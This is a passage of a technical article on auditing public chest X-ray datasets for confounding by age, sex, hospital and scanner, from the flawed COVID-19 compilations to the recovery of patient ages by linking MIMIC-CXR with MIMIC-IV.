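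*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) shows which of these collections contained which others. Many of the images came from two sources.

The Guangzhou collection has more than 5,000 X-rays from a women's and children's hospital in southern China. Two experts labeled each image as normal, viral pneumonia or bacterial pneumonia. The patients were 1 to 5 years old, but the collection does not give their individual ages.

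The Cohen collection, which Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues assembled in 2020, gathers images from journal articles and from websites where doctors share cases. By August 2020 it had about 650 images, 450 of them from patients with COVID-19. It gives ages for only some patients, of whom the youngest was 20 and the mean age was 54.

In the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a popular compilation on Kaggle, the normal and viral pneumonia images came from Guangzhou. The COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection, the website of an Italian radiology society and 43 publications. The compilers kept no metadata except the source of each image, but that is enough to roughly reconstruct the patients' ages. The counts below are for an early version.

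| Label | Images | Source | Likely ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,341 | Guangzhou | 1 to 5 |
| Viral pneumonia | 1,345 | Guangzhou | 1 to 5 |
| COVID-19 | 219 | Cohen collection, Italian website, publications | Mostly adults; 20 or over where the Cohen collection gives an age |

The same can be done for another compilation by sorting the images by label and source, then tracing each source back to a hospital or a published case. Some sources give an age for each patient, some only a range, and some nothing. The reconstructed table should show which applies, because entering "3" for every Guangzhou image, for example, would present a guess as a recorded age.

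Compilers sometimes copy only part of a collection. COVIDx, another compilation from 2020, includes the COVID-19 images from the Kaggle database but not its images of children. Most of the normal and pneumonia images in COVIDx came from a set that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) selected from ChestX-ray14. A third compilation, by the company V7, combined the Guangzhou and Cohen collections directly, so it did compare children with adults.

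The same image can also enter a compilation twice, by different routes. The COVIDx team removed images that shared a web address, but Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues still found two records of a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1°C and nearly identical case notes. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model's test score may be inflated because it was trained on the same image.

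Collections also change over time, so it helps to record the version and download date. The Cohen collection, for example, later added images from a hospital in Hannover, Germany. Anyone who trains a model on Cohen images and tests it on the Hannover images needs to know whether the training version already contained them.

### Why adjustment fails when ages do not overlap

Researchers normally adjust for age by comparing patients with and without a disease at the same age, then averaging the results over all ages. For this to work, both kinds of patient must occur at every age in the data:

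0 < P(COVID-19 | age = a) < 1 for every age a.

Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. It fails when the Guangzhou children are the only patients without COVID-19 and the Cohen adults are the only patients with it, because the probability of having COVID-19 is then 0 from ages 1 to 5 and 1 from age 20 upwards.

Suppose that the lower lungs are on average 30 units brighter in the COVID-19 images than in the normal ones. Ignoring every other difference between the two groups, this number is the sum of two effects:

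30 = effect of COVID-19 + effect of being an adult.

The disease might account for all 30 units, 10 of them or none, and the data fit each possibility equally well. More images of the same kind would only make the 30-unit figure more precise.

The usual statistical methods all run into this problem. Matching fails because no healthy and infected patients are the same age. Weighting gives more influence to patients who are rare in the data, but these data include no healthy adults or infected children. Regression produces an estimate only by assuming that a trend in one age range continues into another, which these data can't be used to check. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues conclude that correcting the images for such separate age ranges "seems an impossible task".

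A model that only distinguished children from adults would separate the COVID-19 images from the rest with an AUROC of 1.0. A model that used only age reached 0.70 in the earlier hypothetical example, where the age groups overlapped.

The solution is to add different patients, such as healthy adults or children with COVID-19. The Cohen collection had about 20 images with no finding, which is too few. If all 20 were of adults and a model wrongly flagged two, its estimated false positive rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%.

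### How shoulder bones revealed the problem

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues (2023) discovered the children by accident while testing a way for doctors and programmers to improve a model together. Using the Kaggle database as their example, they trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to sort the images into normal, viral pneumonia and COVID-19. It classified 91.1% of the test images correctly.

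The team then made explanation maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In one COVID-19 image, the model had relied heavily on the letter R that marks the patient's right side. To discourage this, the team hired crowdworkers to outline the lungs, throat and torso on nearly 3,000 images, and retrained the model with a penalty for using anything outside the outlines. Accuracy rose to 94.5%.

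Three computer scientists, three information systems researchers and four doctors looked at the new maps together, and only the doctors noticed that some maps highlighted the area around the shoulder. In a child, a growth plate separates the rounded top of the upper arm bone from the shaft, and it closes as the skeleton matures. When the team looked up where the images came from, they found that every normal and viral pneumonia image showed a child, while most of the COVID-19 patients were adults.

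In one of two further experiments, they dropped the COVID-19 images and trained a model to tell healthy children from children with viral pneumonia. It was right 93.9% of the time. The difference between children and adults cannot explain that result. However, the collection has no patient numbers, so the same child may have had images in both the training and test sets.

In the other experiment, they kept the COVID-19 images but replaced the children with patients from ChestX-ray14. Accuracy was only 67.2%.

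Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 67.2%, but several changes other than age could have contributed, so the fall does not measure the effect of age. The new images came from another hospital, and software had extracted their labels from radiology reports. The dataset had also shrunk from 2,905 images to 1,325, and the team trained this model without the outlines and the penalty.

The makeup of the test set also shows that the earlier model had learned more than age. The set contained 336 normal images, 337 of viral pneumonia and 54 of COVID-19. A model that could only tell children from adults would identify the COVID-19 images but couldn't separate the other two labels. If it labelled all the children's images viral pneumonia, it would be right for 391 of the 727 images, or 54%. The earlier model was 94.5% accurate, so it must have used some difference between healthy and sick children. Age alone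 could still explain how it told COVID-19 from the other two labels.

The explanation maps show that the shoulder influenced some of the model's answers, but not how many answers would have changed without it. They were useful mainly because they led the doctors to question the data. A table of labels and sources would have revealed the same problem before training.

### How common the mistake was

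Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed studies from January to October 2020 of models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, examined 62 in detail, and judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use.

The review's preprint (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) covered 61 studies. Sixteen used the Guangzhou collection as a control group, and they commonly failed to mention that the patients were aged 1 to 5. These were half of the 32 studies that used public data and so could have made this mistake. *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication*, by Driggs, Selby and colleagues from the same group, reported that a "surprising number" of studies had used children's images unknowingly.

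The mistake spread partly because people renamed the data. Many papers credited the Guangzhou images to Paul Mooney, who had posted them on Kaggle, instead of to the team that had collected them. Roberts and colleagues call collections assembled from others and redistributed under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". In one study, the supposedly external test set included both of the collections used for training.

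Poor reporting also made the mistake hard for readers to notice. Of the 37 deep-learning studies in the preprint, 26 did not describe the patients in their training and test sets, for example by age and sex.

Problems other than the children also made the models unfit for use, since 45 of the 61 studies did not use the Guangzhou collection as a control group. Small samples, uncertain diagnoses and a lack of testing on outside data were common. The review shows that the mistake was widespread, but not how much it raised any particular model's accuracy.

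### Separating age from hospital and scanner

In the Kaggle database, the label is tied to the hospital as closely as to age. Every normal image came from Guangzhou and none of the COVID-19 images did, so a model could learn to separate the two groups by how the Guangzhou scanners process images, without using any information about the patient. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes merging separate positive and negative collections as introducing "near worst-case confounding".

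The view causes a similar problem. The Guangzhou images are all AP, while the Cohen collection has both AP and PA views. A model trained on both collections could learn to treat a PA view as a sign of COVID-19. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two Spanish collections, where COVID-19 was more common in AP views, which are typical of patients imaged at the bedside.

Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for these shortcuts by hiding the lungs. Models could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of 0.92 to almost 1. The collections included X-rays of the Guangzhou children, and blacking out the middle of an X-ray can leave the shoulders visible. The models may therefore have relied on signs of the patient's age, the scanner or both.

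*Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test without the Guangzhou children. The researchers combined 424 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 4,878 control images from CheXpert, where nearly all patients are adults. Removing the lungs from the images hardly reduced the model's performance. Comparing small children with adults cannot explain this result, but age differences among the adults could have contributed, because the two groups were not matched by age and the bones and heart remained visible.

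Even a single collection can contain such clues. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia using only images from PadChest, which comes from one Spanish hospital. Even with the lungs removed from the images, the model reached an AUROC of almost 0.88. Taking all the patients from one hospital removes differences between hospitals, but patients can still differ in age, severity of illness and the scanner used.

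Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, controlled for age but not for hospital. They took COVID-19 images from a Spanish hospital group and normal images from the American RSNA set. They trained six models, each on patients from one age band, such as 50 to 60, with equal numbers of normal and COVID-19 images. The models were right 94% to 99% of the time when tested on patients from the age band they were trained on.

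Age can hardly explain these results, because each age band contained as many normal images as COVID-19 ones. The 0 to 40 band may be an exception, since ChestX-ray14, the source of the RSNA set, includes children. But all the COVID-19 images came from Spain and all the normal ones from the United States, so the models could have reached the same accuracy by recognising the source.

The models became less accurate as the test patients' ages moved further from those in training, though accuracy mostly stayed above 90%. This is better evidence of an effect of age, because the same model is tested on different ages. It is still not conclusive, because older patients often have more severe disease and more medical equipment on their X-rays, as the researchers note, which could make their images harder to classify.

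A more direct test would give a trained COVID-19 model X-rays of healthy children and healthy adults from the same collection. ChestX-ray14 is suitable because it records age and view, and its images predate the pandemic, so any COVID-19 diagnosis would be a false positive. If the model flagged 40% of healthy adults but 2% of healthy children aged 1 to 5 in the same view, neither COVID-19 nor a different hospital could explain the gap. The tester would still have to check whether the hospital used different scanners for children.

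To measure the effect of the source, a tester would compare healthy people of the same age and sex from two collections. Prajapati, Raj and colleagues (2021) used part of this design in *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of two collections an image came from, using images with the same label, such as normal images from CheXpert and the RSNA set. High accuracy means that the source is recognisable, but without matching for age, it doesn't show whether the classifier relied on differences between the scanners or between the patients. Age is an obvious clue when one of the collections is the Guangzhou set, which contains only children's X-rays.

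According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, testing on data from another hospital may not expose these shortcuts either, because that data can contain the same ones. A model that has learned to tell adults from children will do well on any outside test set that also combines infected adults with healthy children.

### Whether these collections are still in use

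The Guangzhou collection is still in circulation. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the public datasets, but clearly describes it as paediatric and warns that models trained only on adults transfer poorly to children. For COVID-19, the paper points to a newer collection, MIDRC-RICORD, with 998 images from 361 patients at four international sites. The Guangzhou images remain appropriate for studying pneumonia in young children, which is what they show.

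It is less clear whether developers still train COVID-19 models on the 2020 compilations, but reviews still include results from the early studies. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (2025) highlights a model with 100% accuracy, while warning that early results of 95% to 100% were probably wrong because test images had also been used in training. A study can have this fault as well as the separate one of using children as controls. Readers who see such a figure should check which images the study used.

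### Checks before merging

Most of these checks take far less time than training a model:

1. Trace every image to a hospital or published case, and keep its source, original file name and patient number in the merged collection. Record the version of each source.
2. Search for duplicates by comparing the images themselves as well as their file names and web addresses. Then put all images of the same patient in either the training set or the test set.
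3. Count the images for each combination of label, source, view and age band. Use the age ranges from the original papers where individual ages are missing, and mark them as ranges.
4. Look for labels that share no ages or no sources with the labels they will be compared with. If there are any, find other patients before training. Roberts and colleagues recommend matching the groups' demographics, which is impossible if nobody knows the ages.
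5. Train a small classifier to identify the source among images with the same label, matched by age and sex where possible. If it succeeds, the source can act as a shortcut wherever it is related to the label.
6. Ask a radiologist to look at a random sample from each label and source. A radiologist would probably have noticed that the Guangzhou patients were small children.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises large collections of chest X-rays and flags images for a person to review.

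## Measuring how disease labels vary with age and sex

Once the ages and sexes are reliable, an auditor can measure how strongly each label is associated with them. The basic tool is a prevalence table, which gives the share of images with each label for every age band and sex. The PadChest figures below come from *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis*, which reports 96,274 frontal images of 63,938 patients. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways often caused by smoking.

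| Label | Under 60 | 60 and over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.3% | 20.2% | 41.2% | 31.0% |
| COPD signs | 6.8% | 20.7% | 6.8% | 21.8% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.1% | 14.7% | not given | not given |

COPD signs are about three times as common in men as in women, and cardiomegaly is seven times as common in older patients as in younger ones.

An auditor can check such a table for internal consistency, because the rates by age and the rates by sex must average to the same overall rate. Patients aged 60 and over account for 53% of the images, so the COPD rates by age imply 14.2% overall. With equal numbers of men and women, the rates by sex imply 14.3%. That would be about 13,700 images, which is plausible since *PadChest* (2019), the collection's own paper, counts 14,557 reports with COPD signs.

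The "Normal" rates are less consistent. The overall rate is 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the gap is 15 to 20 points in the same study's yearly figures. Pooling the years could shrink the gap only if women's images came mostly from years with few normal results, so one of the figures may be wrong.

The table shows that an age difference between men and women cannot fully explain why men have COPD signs more often, at least with two age bands. Even if every man in PadChest were 60 or over, the rate for that age band would predict COPD signs in only 20.7% of men's images, but the actual figure is 21.8%. To find out how much of the difference age explains, the auditor needs a separate rate for each combination of age band and sex, such as women aged 60 and over.

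Splitting the data by age and sex soon produces small groups. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) reports only 511 ChestX-ray14 images of women aged 80 and over. If 13 of them showed cardiomegaly, the prevalence would be 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 4.3%. The true uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats every image as a different patient, and ChestX-ray14 averages 3.6 images per patient. People who are ill for a long time also get more X-rays, so a rate per image is usually higher than a rate per patient.

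Missing values can distort every row of the table. Among the normal and COVID-19 images in POLCOVID, the share with COVID-19 is 47% for men and 43% for women, based on Suwalska and colleagues' counts. It falls to 34% when images without a recorded sex are included, because most of those are normal.

### Separating age from sex and view

*Gender- and Age-Associated Variations in the Prevalence of Atelectasis, Effusion, and Nodules* (Yayan, Biancosino and colleagues, 2025) measured the prevalence of three findings in ChestX-ray14. Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung, and a nodule is a small round spot.

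| Finding | Under 40 | 40 to 60 | Over 60 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 6.8% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Pleural effusion | 8.2% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Nodule | 4.9% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 5.8% |

Atelectasis and effusion are about twice as common in the oldest age band as in the youngest, but their rates hardly differ between the sexes. The strong link between sex and COPD signs in PadChest therefore doesn't hold for every finding, so an auditor has to measure each label separately.

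Yayan and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a finding while the others stay fixed. The odds of a finding are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Each extra year of age raised the odds of atelectasis by 1.6%, which compounds to 89% over 40 years. The odds were 41% lower in PA views than in AP views.

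The view probably doesn't cause much of that difference, because patients too ill to stand typically get AP views. Holding the view fixed can remove some of the link between old age and serious illness along with any effect of the technique. Publishing results both with and without this adjustment is safer.

Regression results are also easy to misread. For nodules, the paper reports 38% higher odds in men, but the raw rates, 5.8% in men and 5.4% in women, correspond to odds only 8% higher. The regression allows the effect of sex to change with age, so the 38% applies to a patient aged zero with an AP view. The paper's figures imply that the odds ratio shrinks by about 0.5% with each year of age. At age 50, men's odds are only about 7% higher, which agrees with the raw rates.

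### Standardisation

The crude (overall) prevalence of a label depends on how common the label is at each age and on how many patients of each age the collection contains. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* gives a mean age of 46 years for ChestX-ray14, 56 for PadChest and 60 for CheXpert. A finding that becomes more common with age would have a higher crude prevalence in CheXpert even if it were equally common among patients of the same age in all three collections.

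Direct standardisation removes this effect by recomputing each collection's prevalence as if all of them had the same mix of ages and sexes:

standardised prevalence = Σₛ wₛ × pₛ

Here s is one combination of age band and sex, pₛ is the prevalence in that group, and wₛ is the group's share of a chosen standard population. The shares add up to 1.

In an invented example that groups patients only by age, a disease affects 2% of those under 50 and 10% of those aged 50 or over in each of two collections.

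| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients under 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Crude prevalence | 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6% | 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2% |
| Standardised to an even age mix | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% | 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6% |

The crude difference of 2.4 points came entirely from the age mix.

When rates within age groups differ between collections, the choice of standard population can change which collection has the higher prevalence. For example, if the disease affects 4% of younger patients and 8% of older ones in collection C, its prevalence with an even age mix is 6%, the same as in A and B. C's prevalence is lower than theirs when standardised to A's older population (6.8% against 7.6%) but higher when standardised to B's younger one (5.6% against 5.2%). An auditor should therefore publish the rate in each group as well as the standardised figure.

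Standardisation also needs an age for most of the images, and VinDr-CXR doesn't have one. Nguyen and colleagues report an enlarged aorta in 15.65% of its training images but only 7.33% of its test images. Their published ages are lower for the test set, so age might explain part of that gap. But age can't explain why interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue) rises from 1.01% in the training set to 7.37% in the test set, or why calcification rises from 1.18% to 6.47%. Both usually become more common with age, so a younger test set should have less of them. These increases may come from labelling, since five radiologists annotated each test image and only three annotated each training image.

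### ChestX-ray14 compared with CheXpert

Badawy and colleagues applied direct standardisation to five labels that ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert share, using a spreadsheet and only the metadata. They divided the patients into ten groups by sex and five age bands, calculated the prevalence of each label in each CheXpert group, and weighted those rates by the size of the same groups in ChestX-ray14. CheXpert marks some labels as uncertain, and the researchers counted these as negative. Only five records lacked an age or sex. In the table, consolidation means that fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, and edema is excess fluid in the lung.

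| Label | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | CheXpert, standardised | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 4.16% | 6.12% | 5.66% | 25% |
| Atelectasis | 10.31% | 15.16% | 13.21% | 40% |
| Pleural effusion | 11.88% | 39.98% | 31.07% | 32% |
| Edema | 2.05% | 23.75% | 16.91% | 32% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.48% | 11.93% | 9.08% | 31% |

By this calculation, age and sex explain about 25% to 40% of the crude differences. Most of the effect probably comes from age, since 55% of the CheXpert images are of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 24% in ChestX-ray14. (*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* gives only 33% for CheXpert, but that is hard to reconcile with a mean age of 60.)

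However, a second table in the paper, which adds confidence intervals, contradicts these figures, giving a standardised prevalence of 39.18% for effusion instead of 31.07%, and 15.52% for atelectasis instead of 13.21%. With the second table's figures, age and sex would explain only 3% of the effusion gap, and the atelectasis gap would grow.

The lower figures are more believable. CheXpert's patients are older, and atelectasis becomes more common with age in ChestX-ray14, so a younger age mix should lower its prevalence. MIMIC-CXR allows a rough check for effusion, which appears in 17.2% of its images of patients under 60 and 29.8% of the rest. If effusion rises with age by the same proportion in CheXpert, its standardised prevalence would be about 33.5%, which is much closer to 31% than to 39%.

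Weighting also cannot supply reliable disease rates for children in CheXpert, which has only three images of patients under 18, all of girls. ChestX-ray14 has 5,241, or 4.7% of its total. Almost all of the 103 CheXpert images that an earlier count placed in the 0 to 18 band were therefore of 18-year-olds. The paper does not describe how the main calculation handled these groups, but a spreadsheet sum treats an empty group as having a prevalence of zero. If boys and girls were both counted as zero, the standardised figures are too low, and the figures for adults alone would be about 32.6% for effusion and 5.9% for consolidation. Age and sex would then explain roughly a tenth of the consolidation gap instead of a quarter, assuming that ChestX-ray14's own rate stays about the same without the children.

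The share of the gap that age explains also depends on which collection's ages are used as the standard. Weighting Yayan and colleagues' effusion rates for ChestX-ray14 by CheXpert's ages raises the prevalence only to about 13%, far below CheXpert's 40%, so age explains less than a tenth of the gap. Standardising CheXpert to ChestX-ray14's ages removes more percentage points because effusion is much more common in CheXpert. For atelectasis, whose crude rates are closer, age explains roughly 30% of the gap by the same calculation, not far from the published 40%.

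Most of the difference in effusion and edema remains whichever way the calculation runs. Hospitals differ in whom they X-ray and how, and the labels come from different software. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes a labelling error in MIMIC-CXR, where the program that also labelled CheXpert marked a patient as having pneumonia although the radiologist's report said there was no sign of it. How uncertain labels are handled also matters. Badawy and colleagues repeated their analysis without them but published no figures for that version.

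### Scoring possible shortcuts with G-AUDIT

Prevalence tables show how a label varies with age and sex, but not whether a model could detect either from the image. They also make it hard to compare age with other possible shortcuts, such as the scanner. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration present a method called G-AUDIT. It scores every recorded attribute on how strongly it is related to the label and how well a model could detect it from the image.

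**Utility** measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a label that is present with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the label is certain.

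In PadChest, about 14.3% of the images have COPD signs, which gives an entropy of 0.592 bits. Knowing the patient's sex lowers the average entropy to 0.557 bits. This reduction of 0.035 bits is only about 6% of the uncertainty, even though COPD signs are three times as common in men as in women. G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of categories, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by chance.

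**Detectability** measures how well a model can predict the attribute, such as age, from the image. The researchers divide the collection into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the attribute for each image in the remaining part. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The detectability score is the mutual information between the predictions and the recorded values.

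If the disease changes the image, a model could predict that a patient is old from an enlarged heart, which is a sign of the disease and not a shortcut. To prevent this, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models on the images with and without the disease. They do not do this when the label depends on the contents of the data, as when a person judges the wording of a medical note, because splitting by label can then create a link between the attribute and the data where none exists.

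Attributes with both high utility and high detectability rank highest, and an auditor should check these first. The scores can't be used to tell a shortcut from legitimate evidence, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the disease.

#### Skin lesions

The researchers tested the method on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, after reducing the labels to malignant or benign.

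| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original size was more informative about cancer than the patient's age and far easier to detect, even though the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training. The original size is probably a proxy for the camera or clinic, which leaves traces that remain after resizing. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a set of skin cancer images from two clinics, one for high-risk patients and the other a general practice. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion.

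Age had fairly high utility but the lowest detectability of all. One reason may be that the model had to choose among 18 five-year age bands, which is much harder than telling old patients from young ones. Sex gave almost no information about the label. Neither result can be assumed to hold for chest X-rays, where classifiers can tell men from women almost perfectly and some labels differ strongly by sex.

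#### The worst case

A utility of 0.05 means little to most developers, so G-AUDIT has an optional step that translates it into a loss of accuracy. The researchers give the images an artificial marker that a model can always detect, such as a watermark in a fixed place. At first the marker matches the label perfectly. They then weaken the link by flipping the marker in varying shares of the images, chosen at random, and train a diagnostic model at each strength.

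They test every model on two test sets. In one, the marker is related to the label as it was in training. In the other, they reverse the relationship, so every healthy image has the marker value that suggested disease in training. The difference in AUROC between the two sets estimates the largest drop that a real attribute of the same utility could cause. For the leading attributes in the skin collection, it was about 0.2.

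This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because real attributes are harder to detect than the watermark and few clinics would reverse the relationship completely. For age, a complete reversal would mean that cancer was as typical of the clinic's young patients as it had been of the old in the training data.

#### Missing values as attributes

The skin-lesion audit left out every image with a missing attribute, so it could not show whether missing attributes were related to cancer. Its scores also may not hold for the images it left out.

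Drenkow and colleagues included missing values when they audited a table of 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict whether patients would die. Some of the table's 40 features were flags showing that a measurement, such as temperature or a blood test, was missing. These flags made up a large proportion of the possible shortcuts that were easiest to detect, partly because the table stores a missing temperature as a negative number, which any model can detect. But a missing test can still provide information about the patient, because doctors decide whom to test.

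Someone auditing an image dataset can do the same by adding "age missing" and "sex missing" to the list of attributes. In VinDr-CXR, "age missing" would probably have high utility because it is linked to the label "no finding".

### Why an association does not prove use

A high score shows only that a model could use age. A diagnostic model may instead find signs of the disease that predict the label so well that age adds nothing. As Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher on G-AUDIT, told ICT&Health, "we have little control over which features a model ultimately uses".

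A trained model can also retain information that is of almost no use for its task, so finding an attribute in the model does not show that it helps with diagnosis. Drenkow and colleagues took models trained to recognise malignant lesions and retrained only the last layer to predict other attributes. The retrained models identified the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect). Yet sex had a utility of only 0.003, so it could hardly have helped with the diagnosis.

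*ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit that searches a model's internal numbers for information such as a patient's sex, found that one chest X-ray model separated men from women almost completely in 1,491 samples from MIMIC-CXR. In a test on artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of 12 detection methods raised false alarms. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms. However, even a correct detection shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it to make a diagnosis.

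To show that a model uses age, a tester has to break the link between age and the label and see whether the model performs worse. One way is to pair diseased patients with healthy patients of the same age and sex, as Sharma did.

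## Recovering missing ages and sexes

A developer can pair patients by age and sex only if both are known. If they are missing, the developer has six options, ranked here from most to least reliable.

| Option | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the hospital record | The key that links released images to real patients | Outsiders rarely have access |
| Link to a companion database | A patient number that both databases share | Some patients have no match |
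| Read the report text | Reports that still mention age or sex | De-identification often deletes the age |
| Estimate from the image | A model tested on similar patients | Errors can be related to disease |
| Impute statistically | Other recorded information that predicts the missing value | Depends on why the value is missing |
| Keep "unknown" | Nothing | The patients drop out of comparisons |

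Keeping "unknown" recovers nothing, but it also adds no errors, so it is often better than a poor estimate.

### The hospital record

A hospital can calculate a patient's exact age at the time of an X-ray from the birth date and the imaging date. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* did this for VA-CXR, a collection from the US Veterans Health Administration, using birth dates from the agency's data warehouse and imaging dates from the DICOM headers.

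The team behind a de-identified collection can do the same if it kept the key linking its random patient numbers to the real ones. It can then publish the ages without the birth dates. This is the only way to obtain the true ages for VinDr-CXR, whose released files contain neither birth dates nor patient numbers.

### Linking MIMIC-CXR to MIMIC-IV

*From Detection to Mitigation* describes MIMIC-CXR as including age and sex, while *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* treats both as unavailable. The images come without this information, but the companion database MIMIC-IV has it for most patients.

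The MIMIC-CXR images lack age and sex fields because of how Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) de-identified them. Their paper, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*, lists the settings they chose from the DICOM standard, which do not include the option to retain patient characteristics such as age and sex.

MIMIC-IV contains hospital records from the same Boston hospital, for 364,627 patients in recent versions. Researchers can use it after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. The link takes three steps:

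1. Find the patient number of each image in MIMIC-CXR's record list.
2. Find the same number in MIMIC-IV's table of patients, and copy the sex, the "anchor age" and the "anchor year". The anchor age is the patient's age in the anchor year.
3. Calculate the age at the time of the X-ray:

age at X-ray ≈ anchor age + (year of X-ray − anchor year)

The calculation works even though the dates in both databases are false. To hide the real dates, the team moved all of a patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200, using a different random shift for each patient. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) confirms that a patient's shift is the same in both databases, so the time between any two events in that patient's care is correct.

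MIMIC's online documentation gives the example of a patient who was 60 in the anchor year 2153. If this patient had an X-ray in 2155, they were about 62 at the time. The result can be off by a year because the databases don't include birthdays.

The recorded times agree closely enough to match X-rays to individual emergency department visits. *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) found X-rays taken between a patient's arrival and departure for 46,106 patients.

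Some researchers skip the third step. *Towards Predicting Temporal Changes in a Patient's Chest X-ray Images* (2024) used the anchor age for both images in a pair, on the grounds that most patients' records span a short time. But MIMIC-CXR covers six years, so a patient with an anchor age of 58 could have been 63 at the time of an X-ray. That patient would be in the wrong group in a comparison of patients under and over 60.

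The ages of very old patients need separate handling. MIMIC-IV gives everyone over 89 in the anchor year an age of 91, so the formula returns 93 for an X-ray two years later, whether the patient was 92 or 101. Putting these patients in a broad age band, such as 80 and over, avoids nearly all of the problem.

The meaning of the sex field is less certain. MIMIC defines it as the patient's "genotypical sex", while *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* calls it self-reported. Hospitals rarely test chromosomes, so the field most likely contains whatever staff entered at registration.

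#### Patients without a match

In the study that found no age or sex for 5.4% of its MIMIC-CXR patients, the researchers warned that these patients might differ from the rest. A more harmless explanation is that many of them may have been among the 15,748 patients, 5.0% of the total, whom MIMIC-IV's maintainers removed in November 2022 to keep as a private test set. Two years before the removal, Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) had reported ages and sexes in *CheXclusion* for 65,079 MIMIC-CXR patients, all but 0.5% of the collection.

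If the maintainers chose their test patients at random, about 5.0% of MIMIC-CXR's patients would have lost their match. Adding the 0.5% already absent in 2020 almost exactly accounts for the 5.4%. Most of these gaps would then be unrelated to age, sex or illness. However, the release notes do not describe how the maintainers chose the patients.

The share of matched patients also depends on the field. The same study found race for only 79.0% of patients, because it took race from hospital admissions and many people in MIMIC-IV visited only the emergency department. *DF-DM* (2024) excluded every patient of unspecified race from MIMIC-CXR, which reduced the data from 371,920 records to 153,128, even though it did not need race to predict sex and disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* also took its attributes from MIMIC-IV but excluded patients only from comparisons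 that required the missing value.

The link can also reveal problems that the images alone do not. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* used the same training and test sets as many earlier studies. After adding ages, the researchers found that the test patients averaged 67.7 years old and the training patients 56.8. Almost three-quarters of the test patients were 60 or over, compared with fewer than half of the training patients. A model's score on this test set therefore mostly reflects how well it works on older people.

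### Reading the report text

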